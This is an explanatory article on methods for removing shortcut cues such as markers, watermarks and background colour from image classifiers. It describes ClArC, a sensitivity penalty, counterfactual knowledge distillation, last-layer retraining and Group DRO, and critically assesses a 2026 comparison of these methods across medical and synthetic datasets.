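*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a family of repairs called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The researchers used SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to look for artifacts in large image collections, including ImageNet, Adience (face photographs) and ISIC (photographs of skin lesions). Typical targets for ClArC are watermarks or rounded image corners that appear in only one class.

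Each version starts with a concept activation vector v for the cue, such as a marker on X-rays. The developer should compute v from images of a single class. If the developer mixed the classes, most of the marked X-rays would come from sick patients, so v would partly represent the disease.

Noise can distort the linear classifier that usually supplies v. Suppose that the marker raises one activation by 1, and that some unrelated noise shifts this activation and a second one by equal amounts. The classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second activation from the first. Its weights then point along (1, −1), although the marker moves the activations only along (1, 0). An alternative is

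v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the activation and q is 1 for images with the marker and 0 for the others. This equals the mean activation with the marker minus the mean without it, which is (1, 0) in the example once the noise averages out. Delzer and Bender found that this version usually led to better repairs.

The projective version of ClArC then removes the cue by inserting an extra step after the chosen layer:

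a′ = a − v × [ v · (a − z) ],

where v now has length 1 and z is the mean activation of images without the cue. The bracket measures how far an image lies from the unmarked images in the cue's direction, and the formula moves it back by that distance. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for lung opacity and one for the marker, with v = (0, 1) and z = (0, 0). A healthy patient's marked X-ray has the activations (0, 3), which become (0, 0). A sick patient's (1, 3) becomes (1, 0), so the evidence of disease survives.

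The result is worse if the marker's direction overlaps with the opacity's. With v = (0.6, 0.8), an unmarked X-ray of a sick patient changes from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), losing more than a third of its opacity signal. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) note in *Reactive Model Correction* that repairs of this type tend to reduce performance on clean data, and propose suppressing the cue only under certain conditions.

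Projection may need no retraining if the cue appears in only one class, because the network already classifies images without the cue reasonably well. If the developer retrains, they should update only the layers after the projection. Otherwise, the earlier layers could learn to represent the cue in a new direction that the projection doesn't remove.

The augmentative version uses the same formula but sets z to the mean activation of images with the cue. The later layers then receive the marker's signal for every X-ray, so the marker no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. At first the network will tend to classify everyone as sick, so the developer must retrain the later layers.

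### Penalising sensitivity to the cue

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced a third version, which leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × ( ∇ₐ[ c · f(a) ] · v )².

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the remaining layers compute from the activation a, and c contains one weight for each class. The quantity in the outer brackets is how fast the weighted scores change as the activation moves in the cue's direction. This penalty resembles the one on input gradients, but it acts on a direction inside the network instead of a set of pixels, so the cue doesn't need to be in a particular part of the image.

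The developer can also exempt a class by setting its number in c to 0. This is useful for a network that recognises both boats and lakes, because water is a shortcut for boats but real evidence for lakes, and projection would remove it for both.

In their experiments, this penalty gave the best balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images with the cue. Both it and the input-gradient penalty got networks to focus on the object when the cue had a definite location, but only the new penalty did so when the cue had none. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy on clean images, for the same reason as with projection.

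They also measured sensitivity directly. After training with the penalty, strengthening the cue raised the class score in about half of the cases, as expected if the cue no longer pushed the score in a consistent direction. The projective and augmentative versions mostly reduced sensitivity only slightly. This comparison is biased towards the penalty because the penalty trains the network on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, so the accuracies are better evidence.

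### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Another approach is to add images that are missing from the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) does this with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). For each image, software generates counterfactuals, which are realistic versions with a small change that flips the network's answer. A teacher, ideally an expert in the subject, then decides whether the right answer has changed too.

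Suppose the software adds a marker to a healthy patient's X-ray, which changes the network's prediction from "healthy" to "sick". The teacher sees that the lungs are unchanged and rejects the new prediction. The software then adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, "healthy". If the software had drawn an opacity in the lung instead, the teacher would have accepted the new prediction and the software would have discarded the image. The developer then retrains the network on the enlarged dataset and can repeat the process.

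The images the method keeps tend to belong to the rare groups, such as healthy patients with a marker. The teacher doesn't have to know about the marker in advance or sort the original images by it. In tests on two datasets, CFKD still worked when the cue matched the label in every training image, which leaves two groups empty. The other repairs that Bender and colleagues compared can't handle this case.

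CFKD depends on good counterfactuals, but often the easiest way to flip a network's answer is to add a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a person. CFKD's generator, SCE, reduces the risk of producing such noise by passing its changes through a diffusion model, a generative network that keeps the images realistic. SCE also follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, changes one feature at a time, and blocks changes it has already tried on the same image.

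On the dataset of small squares with dark or bright backgrounds, CFKD with the SCE generator raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, while CFKD with two of three older generators did not improve it. On images of tissue that may contain cancer, SCE raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, and none of the three older generators helped.

Two controls show that CFKD needs both the teacher's judgement and image changes designed to alter the network's answer. In the first, the teacher accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and the network's accuracy fell to chance. In the second, the same diffusion model varied the training images, but the changes were not designed to alter the network's answer. This raised accuracy by 12 points on smiling faces with a watermark and by 4 on the squares, but not at all on three other datasets.

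The teacher also helps to decide when to stop. Validation accuracy is misleading if the validation images contain the shortcut, so Bender and colleagues use the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. This share rises as the network learns to rely on the lungs, because a counterfactual must then more often change the lungs to flip the network's prediction.

### Counterexamples to a known cue

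A developer who already knows the cue and can paste it into images doesn't need a generator. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a 4 × 4 pixel marker on automobile images. They then added the marker to test images of other things and measured the share of predictions that changed. This share, the network's sensitivity to the marker, was 0.335, compared with 0.012 for a network trained without marked images.

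To repair the network, they continued its training with a small set of correctly labelled counterexamples, half of them automobiles without the marker and half other objects with it. A control network received the same images and labels, but with no markers. Sensitivity fell by 0.234 with the counterexamples and by 0.087 in the control, leaving the repaired network at about 0.101. The counterexamples did better in all five repetitions.

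More than a third of the improvement would therefore have occurred without any marked images, and the repaired network was still about eight times as sensitive as one that had never learned the shortcut. Its accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but this gain probably came partly from the unmarked automobiles, which the control network also received. No explanation method was used to find the marker, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues caution that their experiments don't provide a way to discover unknown errors.

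Concept bottleneck models first score an image for named concepts, such as "wing" or "water", and then predict the label from those scores. A person can see which concepts count towards a label and remove an unwanted one, but the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information. A method called CBDebug therefore uses the person's choice of concept to estimate which training images contain the unwanted cue. It then uses these estimates to rebalance and augment the data before retraining.

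### Last-layer retraining and Group DRO

Once a developer has labels for the cue, they can also use repairs that don't rely on explanations. An explanation-based repair has to outperform these repairs to justify its extra work.

The simplest repair is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as Deep Feature Reweighting. It assumes that the network has already learned to detect the real signal but gives it too little weight in the final layer. If the last layer of an X-ray network computes 3m + o from the marker m and the opacity o, the repair only has to change the weights 3 and 1. The developer freezes all the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a set with equal numbers of images for each combination of marker and disease status, so that the marker no longer predicts the disease.

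The smallest group limits the size of this balanced set. If only eight healthy patients have a marker, the developer can use only eight images from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network has not trained on, because it may have memorised its training images.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, trains the network to do as well as possible on its worst group. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

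min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ],

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the usual algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses.

Group DRO can fail when the network memorises a small group, which brings that group's training loss to zero without improving predictions on new images. It therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the network's weights. The developer can also add C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a chosen constant. The added term is seven times larger for a group of 8 images than for one of 392. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training and validation images, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the balanced set and for validation.

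### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with projection, the sensitivity penalty and CFKD. They used five datasets, four of them in both a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In each of the nine resulting settings, they applied every repair to the same faulty ResNet-18. Every setting except the one with follicle images had 800 training images. Two groups had only eight images each in the symmetric versions, and one group did in the asymmetric versions.

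The squares, watermarked faces and hair photographs are the datasets described earlier. The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images used to detect breast cancer that has spread. They come from two hospitals, and one hospital's images are pinker. The follicle images show ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers determines the stage, but the more mature follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a natural shortcut. The follicle dataset had about 1,200 training images, with 93 in the smallest group.

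The table gives average group accuracy on test images, in per cent. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Setting | Before repair | CFKD | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
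| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean gain | – | 19.4 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

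CFKD was best in six of the nine settings, and the three methods based on explanations had the largest average gains. But most of this advantage comes from the six settings that use squares or faces, where CFKD gained about 23 points on average and last-layer retraining about 2. In the three medical settings, each of the five methods gained between 8 and 12 points on average.

CFKD's lead on the follicles is too small to mean much. The test set had only about 150 images, perhaps a dozen from the smallest group. One more correct answer in a group of that size would raise the average by about two points, which is more than CFKD's lead over last-layer retraining.

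The ranking also changes when methods are compared by worst-group accuracy, on which CFKD did not score highest in any of the medical settings. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. On the symmetric ones, CFKD reached 45.9% and the sensitivity penalty 68.7%. A hospital that wanted to avoid failing one type of patient would therefore choose a different method from one that looked only at the average.

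### Why some repairs failed

Outside the follicle dataset, the balanced set used for last-layer retraining contained only 32 images. In most cases the faulty network had memorised these images and already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the last layer. On the follicle dataset, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, last-layer retraining came second.

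Group DRO also started from a network that had memorised the rare images. On the symmetric squares, it raised accuracy in the rare groups to about 50% but made some predictions in the large groups worse. Projection and the sensitivity penalty improved the rare groups without making predictions in the large groups worse.

The reason CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue images is less clear. The counterfactuals looked realistic to Delzer and Bender. Some changed the cells, while others mainly changed the colour. But judging whether a generated cell looks cancerous takes a pathologist's training, so they couldn't tell what was wrong or which settings to adjust. A developer could face the same difficulty in any specialised field.

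The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Last-layer retraining took a few epochs, or passes through the training data. Projection took at most 25 epochs and usually finished in a minute or two, so the researchers could try many settings. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs, though it never took more than two hours on these small datasets. The sensitivity penalty sometimes needed over 200 epochs for each combination of settings, and small changes in the settings could greatly alter the result. CFKD needed the most computation because it requires training a diffusion model and generating four counterfactuals for each image.

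### Choosing a model with two images per group

Every method except CFKD used the validation images to choose between versions of the repaired network. With only two images in a rare group, one lucky guess raises the average accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points. The more versions a developer tries, the more likely one is to get both images right by chance.

This affected projection and the sensitivity penalty most, because they have many settings. For the asymmetric hair photographs, validation accuracy favoured placing the projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest after the sixth. On the follicles, a different kind of concept vector would have raised projection's score from 76.6% to 81.1%, a gain larger than the difference between several of the methods in the table. The results therefore depend both on how well each method can work and on how well a developer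 can choose its settings.

CFKD avoided the problem by using the teacher's acceptance rate, which doesn't depend on the rare validation images. This is a practical advantage if the teacher is reliable, but it makes it harder to tell how much of CFKD's lead came from the added training images.

### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

Developers rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they had to draw the cluster boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional plot. The table shows label accuracy in the five settings where this worked, measured as the share of images that belonged in the group SpRAy assigned them to.

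| Setting | Most accurate group | Least accurate group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% | 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 98.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.4% | 20.0% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 99.8% | 64.5% |
| Follicles | 96.5% | 63.4% |

The 20% figure is for unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to this group, but only six of the 30 belonged there, and the whole dataset has just ten such images. A method that tries to improve results on the worst group would then mostly optimize for the wrong images. Labels were reliable only for the squares, whose background brightness is a simple, obvious cue.

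Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries. In the hair photographs, it tended to group images by background colour instead of gender. In the symmetric tissue dataset, it separated out images partly covered by a black bar, which appeared in only one class. The researchers hadn't planned either cue and didn't test whether the network relied on them. Someone looking for unknown shortcuts would want to know about both, even though neither helped to label the cue being studied.

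With SpRAy's labels, the repairs generally worked less well. On the follicles, the score fell from 82.7% to 76.1% for last-layer retraining, from 79.2% to 73.5% for Group DRO, and from 79.8% to 68.8% for the sensitivity penalty, which left it below the unrepaired network. Projection was more robust and improved the network in all five settings.

Much of the harm from the wrong labels came from model selection. On the smiling faces, the version of the sensitivity penalty selected on mislabelled validation images scored only 57.0%, but another of its 20 leading versions would have done about as well as the best one trained with true labels. CFKD needs no group labels, so its scores didn't change, and its lead was larger under these more realistic conditions.

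### How fair the comparison is

Bender helped develop CFKD, and Delzer is also an author of the 2025 paper that presents it. Most of the figures for the symmetric datasets appear in both papers, so the 2026 comparison isn't an independent confirmation of the earlier one.

The differences between the papers show how much a comparison can depend on how researchers run the rival method. On the follicles, CFKD scored 83.9% in both papers, but last-layer retraining scored 73.3% in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. On the symmetric tissue images, last-layer retraining instead fell from 71.9% to 63.2%.

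CFKD also received information that the other methods did not. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. The teacher judged four counterfactuals for each of about 1,000 training and validation images, so a real expert would have to make about 4,000 judgements to replace it. The other methods received perfect group labels, which are also valuable, but no new images and no judgements from a teacher.

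In the 2025 paper, CFKD improved accuracy even when the data contained no planted correlation, which suggests that this help matters. Bender and colleagues think the teacher was correcting other, unknown shortcuts, but it could also have been passing on general knowledge of the task. A fairer test would give every method the same amount of an expert's time. For last-layer retraining, for instance, the expert could find and label more images from the rare groups.

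The two methods that don't use explanations were also tested under unfavourable conditions. Last-layer retraining reused training images, against its inventors' advice, because setting some aside would have left even fewer to train the original network. Developers normally use Group DRO to train a network from the start, not to repair a finished one. Delzer and Bender acknowledge both points. They chose small datasets because medical data are often scarce, and because earlier studies had shown that the two methods work well when the rare groups contain hundreds of images.

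A developer with that many labelled images should therefore try last-layer retraining first, since it takes minutes and needs almost no tuning. More data also reduced CFKD's advantage in the 2025 experiments on the squares and smiling faces. Last-layer retraining and the sensitivity penalty improved faster as the datasets grew, but remained behind CFKD at every size tested.

Independent benchmarks with larger datasets are a reason to be cautious about repairs in general. Delzer and Bender cite several with mixed results, including some where ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. To their knowledge, none of these benchmarks had yet included CFKD or the sensitivity penalty, the two methods that did best on average in their own comparison.
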